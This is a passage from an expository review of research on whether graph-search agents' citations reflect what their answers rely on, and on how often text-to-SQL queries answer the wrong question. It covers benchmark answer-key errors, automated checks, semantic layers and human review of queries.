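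In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) ran all three tests on agents that search a graph and then cite entities from it. They took 30 multi-step questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and built a graph of 1,815 entities from the relevant passages and some distracting ones. To limit the effect of memory, they dropped the five questions that the model, Mistral-Small-4, could answer without the graph, leaving 25.

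The study compared three versions of the agent. One could cite freely. The "evidence-first" version had to submit its evidence for checking before it could answer, and the "visited-only" version had its citations rejected if they named an entity it hadn't visited. All three visited about 11 entities per question and cited about two. For each test, a fresh agent answered the same question on an altered graph.

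| Share of answers correct | Free agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Random uncited items removed | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Only cited entities kept | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| All entities kept, but only cited ones have readable text | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% |

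The evidence that citations were necessary is fairly strong. Of the 19 questions the free agent originally got right, it still got 6 right after the cited entities were removed, compared with 18 after a random removal of the same size. The random removal is an important control because an answer can change by chance when the agent is run again. The free agent's output changed in 31% of cases after random removals, compared with 76% after the cited entities were removed.

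Whether the cited entities are sufficient is harder to judge. When only those entities remained, the free agent lost just two correct answers, but the accuracy of the two stricter versions fell sharply. This is surprising because the stricter rules were meant to improve the citations. Terrenzi and colleagues think the agents also depended on the surrounding graph, including neighbours, relations and other clues about where to look. Accuracy mostly recovered when all the entities were present but the agents could read text only from the cited ones, which supports this explanation.

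An agent may need an entity to reach other parts of the graph without using it as evidence for the answer, and the test doesn't separate these two kinds of dependence. The stricter agents also had to follow their citation rules in a graph with only about two entities left, which may have made the task harder for reasons that have little to do with their original citations.

The evidence that uncited entities mattered is even weaker. With them removed, each agent answered two or three fewer questions correctly, and with only 25 questions, each answer changes accuracy by four percentage points. The random removals are not a matching control either, because they took away only about two entities per question, while the agents had visited around nine or ten uncited ones. Terrenzi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is small and the graph artificial. The study also tested only one model,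 so it is better evidence that citations can be incomplete than of how incomplete they usually are.

### Earlier experiments with altered graphs

Researchers had doubts about graph explanations before today's language models existed. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied two kinds of system. Some converted a graph into numbers and combined these with a text model to answer multiple-choice questions, and others recommended music or films. They trained each system on a normal graph, froze the system, and tested it again after altering every edge in the graph.

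Some alterations were simple, such as swapping relations at random or deleting all but ten edges. In the most elaborate one, a program learned to replace relations so that the facts became as implausible as possible while the system still performed well.

The results varied by task. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one system scored 62.0% with no graph, 68.0% with the original graph, 67.7% with the learned alterations and 67.6% with only ten edges left. Most of the benefit therefore can't have come from looking up facts in the graph at test time. On CommonsenseQA, the original graph raised the same system's accuracy from 53.4% to 57.2%, and random swaps eliminated that gain. The learned alterations preserved about half of it, but the program that made them had been trained specifically to keep performance up. Its success shows that a nonsensical graph can work nearly as well as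 a sensible one, but it doesn't show that the facts never matter.

Raman and colleagues also had three raters judge whether the paths given the most weight by the system made sense (readability) and were relevant. They used 30 correctly answered questions for each combination of benchmark and graph version. Even with the original graph, relevance averaged only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and readability about 0.36. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, so the exact scores don't mean much, but people clearly struggled to see these paths as reasons for the answers.

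Language models that read a graph as text seem to depend more on what the graph states. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) cites an attack on RoG in which misleading statements added to the graph reduced RoG's score from 70% to 38%.

### When the model's memory competes with the graph

Canedo ran a larger set of tests on six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six have since been superseded. The models answered 125 questions based on Wikidata. Each prompt came with 50 statements about the right entities, 50 from an unrelated part of the graph, or none. A strict prompt told the model to use only the facts provided and to quote the ones it used, while a permissive prompt invited it to add its own knowledge.

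The scores measure how far the words of an answer overlap with the expected ones, from 0 to 1:

| | Right statements | Unrelated statements | No statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive prompt | 0.627 | 0.231 | 0.299 |
| Strict prompt | 0.579 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

With the permissive prompt, the models did almost as well with irrelevant statements as with none. They answered from memory while an unrelated piece of the graph sat in the prompt, and a system that displayed those statements beside the answer would have given a false impression of its basis. The strict prompt almost eliminated such answers, so the instruction makes a large difference to how far an answer depends on the graph. (The scores are best compared along each row. The two prompts produce differently formatted answers, and Canedo found that the scoring method was too sensitive to format for a fair comparison between them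 when the right statements were present.)

In another experiment, Canedo kept the statements needed to reach the answer and replaced many of the others with irrelevant material. The score barely changed, so the models could evidently find the relevant chain among 50 statements. When a system displays everything it retrieved, much of that material may therefore have played no part in the answer.

Asking for the evidence before the answer had little effect. It raised the score for the quoted evidence by 0.028 and lowered the score for the answers by 0.021.

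A graph that contradicts what a model learned in training is a harder case than one containing unrelated statements. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested this partly by changing single edges in a small graph and asking two-step questions that required a model to accept the changed fact and combine it with others it already had from training. Models often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the changed fact. Sometimes they relied too heavily on the changed fact and failed to use the other knowledge they needed. Simple fine-tuning didn't reliably fix either problem.

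*Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, reports that some studies find models relying too much on memory, while others find them following the documents provided. A third result may partly explain the difference. Models readily accept outside evidence when it is coherent and the only evidence present, but they tend to rely on their memory when some of the evidence supports it and some contradicts it. If the same holds for graphs, a model would be more likely to follow a single clear path than a set of conflicting ones.

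Changing a fact is often a more informative test than removing it. If someone deletes Alaouié's nationality and the model still answers "Lebanese", it might have used memory or another entry in the graph. If they change every such entry to "Peruvian" and the model answers "Peruvian", it must have followed the graph. But the altered run shows only which source the model follows when the graph and its memory disagree. It doesn't show which one the model relied on in the original run, where either could have been enough to produce the answer if they agreed.

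### Measuring the influence of each node

Several methods try to score how much each part of a retrieved graph influenced the answer. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes one node, edge or section of a path at a time and has the model answer the question again. It then shows the user the element whose removal changed the output most often. The graph stores the origin of its parts, so the user can trace that element to its source.

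Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, turn the same idea into a score. They compare the new answer with the original by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how similar these are:

```
importance of a part = 1 − similarity(original answer, answer without the part)
```

A score near 0 means the answer stayed much the same. The system then divides every score by the highest one for that question, so the most influential part always gets 1. This makes the scores easy to rank, but it can make a part look more influential than it was. If a model answers from memory and its wording varies slightly from run to run, some node will still get the top score. The method also removes parts one at a time, so two entries that support the same fact can both look unimportant. The scores are therefore approximate, and computing them takes an extra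 model call for every part tested.

The scores are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true influence of each part. As a substitute, Li and colleagues count a part of the graph as relevant if its meaning is similar to the answer's. By this standard, XGRAG scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it removed nodes, compared with 0.54 for an older method that removes words from text. But the standard favours parts that resemble the answer. In the Kafr Kasem example, "Lebanese" would easily qualify, while the link from the film to its director might not, although the answer depends on both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may bias the evaluation. They tested small models on stories. On one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", the score fell from 0.71 to 0.41 when they stopped merging duplicate entities such as "Watch" and "The Watch".

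Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, obtain exact scores, but for a different quantity. Their method applies to systems that feed the graph to the language model partly as numbers. A component called a graph encoder compresses the retrieved nodes into a numerical summary, and the model receives this along with a text version of the same nodes. Ordinary encoders repeatedly mix each node's information with its neighbours', so nobody can separate the contributions afterwards. Kor Sade and colleagues replaced the encoder with one that adds up a separate term for each node:

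```
total = f(node 1) × w(node 1) + f(node 2) × w(node 2) + ...
```

Here *f* depends only on the node's own description, and *w* on its distance from the other nodes. Each term is that node's exact share of the total, so measuring it doesn't require removing anything or running the model again. On a biomedical benchmark, this method was less accurate than the best ordinary encoder, and the gap was larger when retrieval searched further from its starting nodes. With a one-step search, the first answer was correct 28.5% of the time, against 29.7% for the best ordinary encoder. With a search of up to three steps, the figures were 29.3% and 34.1%.

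The shares are exact only for the encoder's output. The language model then processes that output together with the text, and this computation remains hidden. In one experiment with the three-step search, keeping only the 25 nodes with the largest shares reduced the rate of correct first answers from 29.3% to 21.2%. Removing the other nodes should have done little harm if the shares measured influence on the answer.

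Kor Sade and colleagues looked for the reason in a query about medicines that act on a protein called MAPK1. Three of the roughly 200 retrieved nodes accounted for about 60% of the total. Many nodes with tiny shares, such as drug classes, linked the important ones to each other, and without these connecting nodes the graph fell into separate pieces. The researchers examined only this query in detail, so it isn't clear how much of the overall drop such nodes explain.

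## How often does a query that runs answer the wrong question?

A derivation can be complete and accurate even when the query retrieves the wrong thing, such as the film's country in the Kafr Kasem example. Someone has to compare the query with the question to find the fault, because the database has no record of what the user meant.

In recent tests, the share of wrong answers ranges from under 10% to more than half, and many of the tests are unreliable. Nearly all use SQL, so they are only indirect evidence about SPARQL queries over knowledge graphs.

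### Four kinds of error

A query can use the wrong column or join. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a database of California schools in which one column separates schools from school districts. A query about schools that ignores this column can include districts. Joins can also change what a query counts. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives the example of a query that counts each line on a garage's repair orders as a separate order.

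A query can run but answer the wrong question because the model misread a term. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested three models on a retail database with a table of daily stock levels in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*. The models frequently added up the levels for every day, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today, although the data ended in 2009, so those queries found nothing.

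Some questions are ambiguous. One benchmark question asks how many male patients "underwent testing" in certain years, had a particular disease and didn't stay in hospital. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two queries for it, one that counts examinations and one that counts patients. The first suits someone asking about the hospital's workload, and the second suits someone asking how many people had the disease.

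Finally, a definition can change after someone has written the query. If a company decides to count refunds in a different month, the old query will still run and return a plausible figure.

Choosing the right tables may be easier than working out the right calculation. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, answered 800 questions. It got 48% right when the reference query used no joins and 45% right when the query used three or more, so joins hardly mattered. It got only 28% right when the reference query needed arithmetic, such as a ratio or percentage.

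### Grades 1 through 12

One of the questions about the California schools database asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. Somewhat simplified, the query is:

```
SELECT schools.name
FROM schools JOIN enrollment ON schools.code = enrollment.code
WHERE schools.type = 31
ORDER BY enrollment."K-12" DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The database matches each school to its enrolment figures, keeps only the state special schools (type 31), sorts them by the K-12 column from largest to smallest, and returns the top name. In American usage, the K in "K-12" stands for kindergarten, so the column includes children the question leaves out.

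For example, suppose school A has 300 pupils, 60 of them in kindergarten, and school B has 280, with 10 in kindergarten. The query returns A, but A has only 240 pupils in grades 1 through 12 and B has 270, so the right answer is B. A trace of the wrong answer would reveal no error, because it leads to A's row, where the figure of 300 is correct and matches the official statistics.

If A had only five children in kindergarten, the same faulty query would return the right school, and nobody could tell from the answer that the query was wrong. If the database has no separate figure for kindergarten, the right response is that the question can't be answered from that database.

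Human annotators wrote this query as the reference answer for BIRD, one of the most widely used benchmarks for turning questions into SQL. They also supplied a hint that grades 1 through 12 means K-12. A system that repeats the mistake therefore scores as correct, while one that excludes kindergarten may be marked wrong.

### Errors in the answer keys

Jin and Zhu found many more errors like this in an audit published in January 2026. They examined BIRD Mini-Dev, a 498-question subset of BIRD, and the 121 questions with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark. An AI agent ran test queries and flagged suspected errors. Human SQL experts then checked every flagged case and looked for the same errors in other questions.

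| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the question's logic | 77 | 37 | Latitude and longitude swapped |
| Query misunderstands the data or its structure | 152 | 44 | Districts mixed in with schools |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | K-12 taken to exclude kindergarten |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a "Diagnosis" column |
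| Questions with at least one error | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) | |

Some of the errors in these percentages are ambiguities, and seven of the Spider questions count as faulty because the scoring requires answers without quotation marks and the questions don't mention this. The percentages therefore don't show that over half of the reference queries return wrong results. However, the experts didn't check every question the agent had passed, so they may have missed some errors. The Spider figure is for the reference queries as of August 2025, before the benchmark's maintainers updated them that October.

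To see how much the errors matter, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's larger development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Three others moved nine places, one up and two down. The ranking on the original 100 questions correlated strongly with the ranking on the full set (0.85) but only weakly with the ranking after correction (0.32).

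Many of CHESS's queries had been correct from the start. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's mark from wrong to right, and in 11 of those its original query already matched the correction. In other cases, Jin and Zhu also clarified the question or the hint, which made the task easier. With only 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places in the ranking, so the exact ranks don't mean much.

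For BIRD, two annotators worked independently on each question and an expert reviewed the result, but they missed the errors. An expert-written query is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it might seem. Accuracy scores from before these corrections are also weak evidence and could be too high or too low.

### Two different queries with the same result

Most benchmarks measure execution accuracy. They run the system's query and the reference query on one test database and count the system's query as correct if the results match.

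Two different queries can return the same result by chance. For example, a query that selects every row with an ID above 1 gives the same result as one that selects every row with an ID above 2 if the database has no row with ID 2.

Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt, a tool that searches for a database on which two such queries return different results. It translates both queries into logical constraints and adds the constraint that their results differ. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, then tries to construct such a database with at most five rows per table. If it succeeds, SpotIt runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. A failed search doesn't prove the queries equivalent, because they might differ on a larger database or use SQL features that SpotIt can't translate.

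When SpotIt checked the queries that ten systems had written for BIRD, measured accuracy fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points. The top-scoring system dropped from first place to fourth, and 207 of its queries that had passed the ordinary test differed from the reference query.

The reference query was often at fault when it differed from a system's query, so these differences don't mean that the systems were worse than people thought. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined by hand 50 cases where the top system's query differed from the reference query. The system's query was at fault in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the reference query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the ordinary test but differed from the reference query under SpotIt. The reference query was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three,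 and the systems were wrong in two.

CHESS's score could therefore rise to 81% with Jin and Zhu's corrections but fall from 63.6% to 52.9% under SpotIt, which compares queries with the uncorrected key. The SpotIt score measures how often a system agrees with the reference query in general, and is a poor estimate of how often the system is right.

### How accurate are newer systems?

*A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top entry on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard had a score of 96.7% in May 2026. The leaderboard's reference queries are newer than the ones Jin and Zhu audited, so the 62.8% error rate doesn't directly apply to them. XLANG Lab, which runs the leaderboard, warns that scores may change as it rechecks the scoring.

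High scores don't transfer well to other databases. Varadharajan and colleagues built a benchmark of 900 questions on a single company's data, where a field can hold a list of records that have their own fields. Existing systems that scored 63% to 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored only 27% to 37% on this benchmark. Their own system scored 91.7%, but they designed it for this kind of data, so other companies shouldn't expect the same result without similar work.

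Rumiantsau and Fokeev's retail test better shows what happens when someone simply connects a strong general model to a database. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the table structure and one attempt at each of 99 questions. The models got between 45.5% and 50.5% right. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a system that can inspect the data and retry would probably do better. But some mistakes came from missing information, such as which of two sales tables the company means by "sales", and a better model can't reliably infer that.

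### Checking queries with rules

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tested fixed rules as a safeguard. In its QueryProof system, a small language model writes the SQL, and the rules decide whether to run it and whether to return the result. Before a query runs, the rules reject unknown tables, retired columns and forbidden joins. Afterwards, they check that the query applied the required filters and covered the right period, and that the result isn't empty or impossible.

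The rules passed all 140 queries that Lee knew to be correct. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed them during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on a separate set of questions. The K-12 query would probably pass too, since it uses real columns and a valid join and returns a plausible school.

In the final test, the database could answer 40 of the 80 questions. QueryProof answered 24 of these, all correctly, and declined the other 16 or asked for clarification. It also answered 13 questions that it should have declined or asked about, so 35% of the answers it returned were wrong or unwarranted. The figure for a larger model with no rules was 75%.

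The extra confidence check reduced the number of questions answered. A version without it answered 28 of the 40 answerable questions and got 26 right, so the check's net effect was two fewer correct answers and two fewer wrong ones. These numbers are small, the databases were synthetic, and Lee wrote both the questions and the rules. Lee also found that five phrases in the rules could only have come from the test questions, and removed them before the final run.

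### Agreement and model judges

Another approach is to estimate how likely each query is to be right and decline to answer when the estimate is low. A common way to make the estimate is to have the model write several queries and see whether they agree. Richardson compared this with asking a second model to judge the query. He measured the chance that each method scores a random correct query above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

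Checking whether a query ran and returned rows scored 0.5, so it gave no information about correctness. Agreement among eight attempts scored 0.675. Single judges scored between 0.72 and 0.78, and combining judges from OpenAI and Anthropic raised the score to 0.82. Agreement does worst on simple questions, where the model often makes the same mistake in every attempt. A judge can catch some of these mistakes because it compares the query with the question.

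Even the best score leaves a steep trade-off. The model that wrote the queries was wrong 55% of the time, and Richardson measured how many questions a system could still answer if it aimed for a lower error rate:

| Error rate aimed for | Questions answered | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 38% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 20% | 9% | 14% |

With agreement alone, no threshold met any of these targets. Asking the model to review and revise its own query raised accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet the model gave 99% of its revised queries a confidence score of at least 90%.

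A stronger model would start with fewer errors, so a current system could answer more questions at the same error rate. The error rates in the table may be far off, though, because Richardson counted a query as correct if its result matched that of BIRD's reference query, and the audit found errors in about half of the BIRD questions it examined. A judge that rejected the K-12 query, for example, would have been marked wrong. The comparison between methods is probably still informative.

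Judges can also fail by rejecting almost everything. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, tried two small models as judges. Both caught nearly all of the 104 faulty queries, but the first also rejected 29 of the 33 queries that had passed every test, and the second rejected 32. Better instructions reduced the first model's false rejections to one, but it then caught only 68 of the faulty queries.

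### Writing the definitions down

Many errors arise because the table structure doesn't show what the business means by its terms. A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that supplies these meanings. It might specify that "sales" means online sales and that stock levels from different days must not be added together.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev wrote such definitions in a document of about 4 kilobytes and gave it to the same three models along with the table structure. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points, to between 67.7% and 68.7%, so nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. The differences between the models were not statistically significant, with or without the document. Both work for Cube, which makes semantic-layer software, but the comparison is fair because only the document changed.

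A model can ignore definitions supplied in a document, so some systems also enforce them. Pillai's GROUND checks each query against the approved formulas, joins and filters, and against rules about which rows each user may see. If a query breaks a rule, the model gets up to three chances to fix it or decline. When models had the definitions but no access rules, their queries exposed data that the user wasn't allowed to see on 35% to 47% of questions. Enforcement reduced this to zero. GROUND used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a model given only the table structure, and took 1.3 times as long.

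Pillai scored the system with the same checks that it used to reject queries, so the zero is less impressive than it seems. Enforcement works only for rules that software can test. Even the strongest model sometimes failed to notice that nobody had defined the requested figure, or failed to ask what the user meant.

Other systems go further and have the model pick from approved measures, which software called a semantic layer then turns into SQL. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test by dbt Labs, another maker of such software, in which this raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 84.1% to 100%. When models failed with the semantic layer, they typically declined to answer, whereas models writing SQL directly tended to confidently return a wrong number.

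An ontology, which defines the types of entity and relation in a knowledge graph, can serve a similar purpose. In a 2023 study by Sequeda and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 16.7% of questions about an insurance database when it wrote SQL, and 54.2% when it wrote SPARQL using an ontology of the same data. A later version that checked queries against the ontology reached about 72%. The ontology gave the model definitions that the SQL version lacked, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the graph format.

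### Pre-approved queries

The strictest option is to let a model choose among queries that people have already written. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes such a system, which a large company's sales staff used for about two years. It had a few thousand question templates with blanks for details such as the product, city and date. A model helped the user fill in the blanks, and the system restated the complete question. Once the user confirmed it, fixed software produced the query.

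If a request fits no template, the system declines and suggests similar questions it can answer. Wu calls this "structural abstention" because the system has no way to express an unsupported question. It therefore doesn't need to estimate its own confidence. However, users can only ask questions that someone anticipated. Wu doesn't report accuracy or the share of questions the system declined, so readers can't tell how much this limited users.

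A template can also be wrong, which Wu acknowledges would be a silent bug. Suppose someone wrote a school enrolment template believing that K-12 meant grades 1 through 12. The system would ask the user to confirm a question about those grades, the user would agree, and the query would include kindergarten every time. But fixing the template would correct every later answer that uses it.

### When a definition changes

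Approved queries and definitions also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a January sales report. One definition subtracts a refund from the total for the month in which the company pays it, while another subtracts it from the total for the month of the original sale. With no refunds, both give the same January total. If a customer bought something for 100 in January and got 20 back in February, the January total is 100 under the first definition and 80 under the second.

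Suppose the company switches from the first definition to the second while its database contains no refunds. The old query still returns the correct total, so checking that total against the new definition won't reveal the error. The query starts returning wrong totals when the first late refund is recorded, which may be long after anyone last checked it.

Zhu and colleagues tested 192 combinations of a definition and a query written by a small model. In 144 of them, the query didn't implement the definition, and in 63 of those it still gave the right figure on the current data. Checking against current data would therefore have missed 44% of the faulty combinations.

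In an earlier pilot, 42 of 48 queries written for an old definition failed when tested against a new one. This overstates the effect of the change, because 34 of the 48 had already failed under the old definition. The small models made many mistakes unrelated to the change.

Their remedy resembles SpotIt, but the made-up databases must also obey business rules, such as a ban on refunding more than the customer paid. With eight of these databases per query, they caught 137 of the 144 faulty combinations and rejected none of the 36 that had passed every test. The other 12 were unresolved. The method requires the new definition in a form a computer can run. As Zhu and colleagues point out, anyone who has such a definition can often run it directly and retire the old query, so the method is most useful for saved reports and custom queries that a company can't easily replace.

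Changes to the tables themselves are easier to catch than changes to definitions. QueryProof's rules handled all eight test questions about renamed or retired columns correctly, while the four systems without the rules got none right. A definition can change while every table and column stays the same, and such rules would then miss the change.

A query written before a definition changed can still be right afterward. Someone reproducing last year's published figure, for example, needs last year's definition. To judge whether a query was right, a reader needs to know which version of the definition the user wanted, and a derivation doesn't record that.

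## Can people catch a wrong query by reading it?

Rules, model judges and semantic layers all let some wrong queries through, so the last check is often a person. Many systems display the SQL beside the answer for this reason. But a reader who can follow the SQL may still miss an error in it. Every line of the school query makes sense, and only a reader who remembers that the K in K-12 stands for kindergarten will see the error.

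In experiments, people who know SQL miss many wrong queries. Showing them the query in short pieces helped a great deal in one small study. There is much less evidence about people who can't read SQL.

### Writing SQL compared with checking it

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 questions from BIRD to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the SQL, and they could read and edit each query before running it. The other ten wrote their own SQL in Snowflake, a commercial database platform, using the same data.

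| | Model writes the SQL | Participant writes the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46% | 64% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

The tool cut the time per question by 31%, but its users got fewer answers right. The accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the data are compatible with anything from a 39-point loss in accuracy to a 2-point gain. One participant's tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Excluding that person, accuracy was 50% with the tool and 64% without it, and the evidence for a gap is weaker (p = 0.14).

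One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, which also matched authors called Adams, such as Douglas Adams. The query returned 39 instead of 21, and a reader couldn't tell from the number alone that it was wrong.

Participants thought aloud as they worked, so Ipeirotis and Zheng could check whether people sounded satisfied when they were right. With the tool, 57% of answers were correct when the participant had made a positive remark during the task, against 38% when they hadn't. For people writing their own SQL, the figures were 65% and 67%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 11 recordings were usable, four of them from people using the tool, so the study could easily have missed a real connection. Some of the remarks were also about an intermediate step rather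 than the final answer. Confusion was a more useful sign, since both groups did worse on tasks where they voiced it.

The study has other limits. Each question came with a hint naming the relevant columns and operations, which removed much of the ambiguity that real questions have. Participants received a flat $100, so careless answers didn't reduce their pay. Most importantly, nobody planted errors to see how often people would catch them, and the tool didn't log the model's first draft, so a wrong final answer could come from a mistake the participant overlooked or one they introduced.

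The result has also reversed since the first version of the paper, from November 2025. Ipeirotis and Zheng couldn't trace that version's accuracy figures back to the raw data, so they dropped them and graded every query again.

### What explanation aids show

Researchers have built several kinds of aid for people who have to check a query. For the school query, they would look roughly like this:

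- A **restatement** puts the query into words: "the state special school with the highest K-12 enrolment".
- A **step-by-step explanation** describes each operation and shows the table it produces. The reader sees the schools matched to their enrolment figures, then only the state special schools, then the same schools sorted by K-12.
- A **diagram** draws the two tables as boxes, with a line for the join and labels for the filter and the sorting.
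- A **small example database** lets the reader run the query on a few rows and change the values to see what happens.

All of these make a missing filter or a wrong join easier to spot, but none shows what the K-12 column includes. The example database comes closest, though it would help only a reader who already suspected that kindergarten might matter.

Some aids mainly save time. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng's review of earlier work, people interpreted queries about 20% faster with one kind of diagram than with SQL text, but the evidence that they made fewer errors was weaker.

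### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), 26 people tried to repair queries that earlier models had got wrong. They fixed 55% of the queries by editing the SQL directly, 56% with step-by-step explanations, 60% with diagrams and 53% with a chatbot. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.82).

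In a questionnaire, most participants said the step-by-step explanations helped them find errors, but half said the explanations were no use for repairs. The tool let people replace one column or value with another from a menu, but not add or remove a step. It also gave them little help in checking a repair. The questionnaire answers are opinions, however, and the study didn't measure finding and repairing errors separately.

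Another weakness of the comparison is that Ning and colleagues counted an attempt as direct editing if someone ignored the aid and edited the SQL themselves. Experts used the step-by-step tool about half the time, while beginners used it in 86% of cases. The direct-editing group therefore included more attempts by experts, which could have hidden some benefit from the aids.

A later study involving three of the same researchers had a much more positive result. *SQLucid* (Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that explains a query in numbered steps, highlights the data each step refers to and shows intermediate results. The user can rewrite any step in plain language, and the tool changes the SQL to match. In one example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022 and finds the step "Keep the records where month is January". She changes it to January to March and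 adds a step for the year.

Thirty people tried SQLucid and two older tools, with eight tasks for each. They got 85% of the tasks they completed right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY, which uses menus, and 56% with MISP, which asks multiple-choice questions.

Several differences between the studies probably explain the contrast:

- Every query in the earlier study was wrong, while SQLucid's first query was already right in about 48% of tasks. If people left all of those alone, they fixed roughly 37 of every 52 wrong queries, or 71%. That is much closer to the 53–60% in the earlier study. (This is a rough estimate, because the 48% and the 85% don't cover exactly the same tasks.)
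- SQLucid let people add, delete and rewrite steps, then showed them the new explanation and results. This addressed the main complaints about repairs in the earlier study.
- The SQLucid study had no group that simply edited the SQL, so it shows an advantage over two other tools but not over direct editing.

A smaller follow-up with eight people suggests that most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the text explanation. Accuracy was 81.6% with the text alone and 84.3% with highlighting and intermediate results added. Those features also made people more confident. In the main study, users of SQLucid rated their confidence in its queries at 6.4 out of 7 on average, although 15% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

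### Checking one block at a time

Long queries are hard to check because the reader has to keep many operations in mind at once. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027; released ahead of publication in November 2026) presents DecoVal, a system that cuts a query into smaller queries, or blocks. Each block comes with a short question, and together the blocks reproduce the original query exactly, including any errors.

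One of their examples asks for the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts, where "small" means less than 20% of the average quantity for that part. DecoVal splits the query into four questions:

1. Which parts qualify?
2. What is the threshold for a given part?
3. Which order lines fall below their part's threshold?
4. What is their total revenue per year?

Suppose the query mistakenly uses the average over all parts. This still looks like a sensible threshold in the full query, but the mistake is easy to see in the second block, because the question is about a given part and the SQL never uses one.

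Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students proficient in SQL to each judge one query as a whole and another in blocks, without using a language model. Students rejected wrong queries in 4 of 11 cases when reading them whole and in 10 of 11 when reading them in blocks. In 9 of the 10 block-by-block rejections, they identified the faulty block or one that used its result. Nobody rejected a correct query with either method, but there were only six such cases for each.

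This is the most direct evidence on whether people notice wrong queries, and the difference is large. But it comes from only four wrong queries, written for two questions. The students were volunteers from a pool of 218, and they knew their task was to judge whether a query was right. People checking queries at work would probably be less careful. Judging a wrong query block by block also took longer, with a median of about 16 minutes against 8 for judging it whole, partly because students went on to judge the remaining blocks after finding an error.

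The benchmark labeled both questions as needing no specialist knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about errors like the K-12 one. A language model also writes the question for each block. It doesn't see that block's SQL, so it can't simply describe what the SQL does, but it can still misinterpret the user, and a careful reader may then approve a block that does the wrong thing.

Splitting a query can also hide errors in how the parts fit together. In one case, a join kept some unmatched rows, and a later step turned each of them into an extra line in the result. A language model checking the query approved both parts separately but rejected the whole. It seems sensible to read a long query both in parts and as a whole.

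### Asking a language model for help

People can also ask a model to explain or fix a query they don't understand. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people with varying experience try to repair difficult queries. Each person had up to three tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and one with only a search engine, with 20 minutes per task.

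People completed 32 of 43 repair tasks with the model and 5 of 16 without it. But 9 of the 32 repairs made with the model were wrong, even though everyone knew from the start that the query contained an error. People don't have that warning in everyday use. Only one of the five repairs made without the model was correct, but five repairs are too few for a comparison.

Most participants checked a repair by tracing the SQL clause by clause or by running it and looking at the output. Only three compared individual rows with what the task required. Checking took a median of 1.3 minutes per task, while understanding the problem took 5.5. Two participants said that with more time they would have built a small test database.

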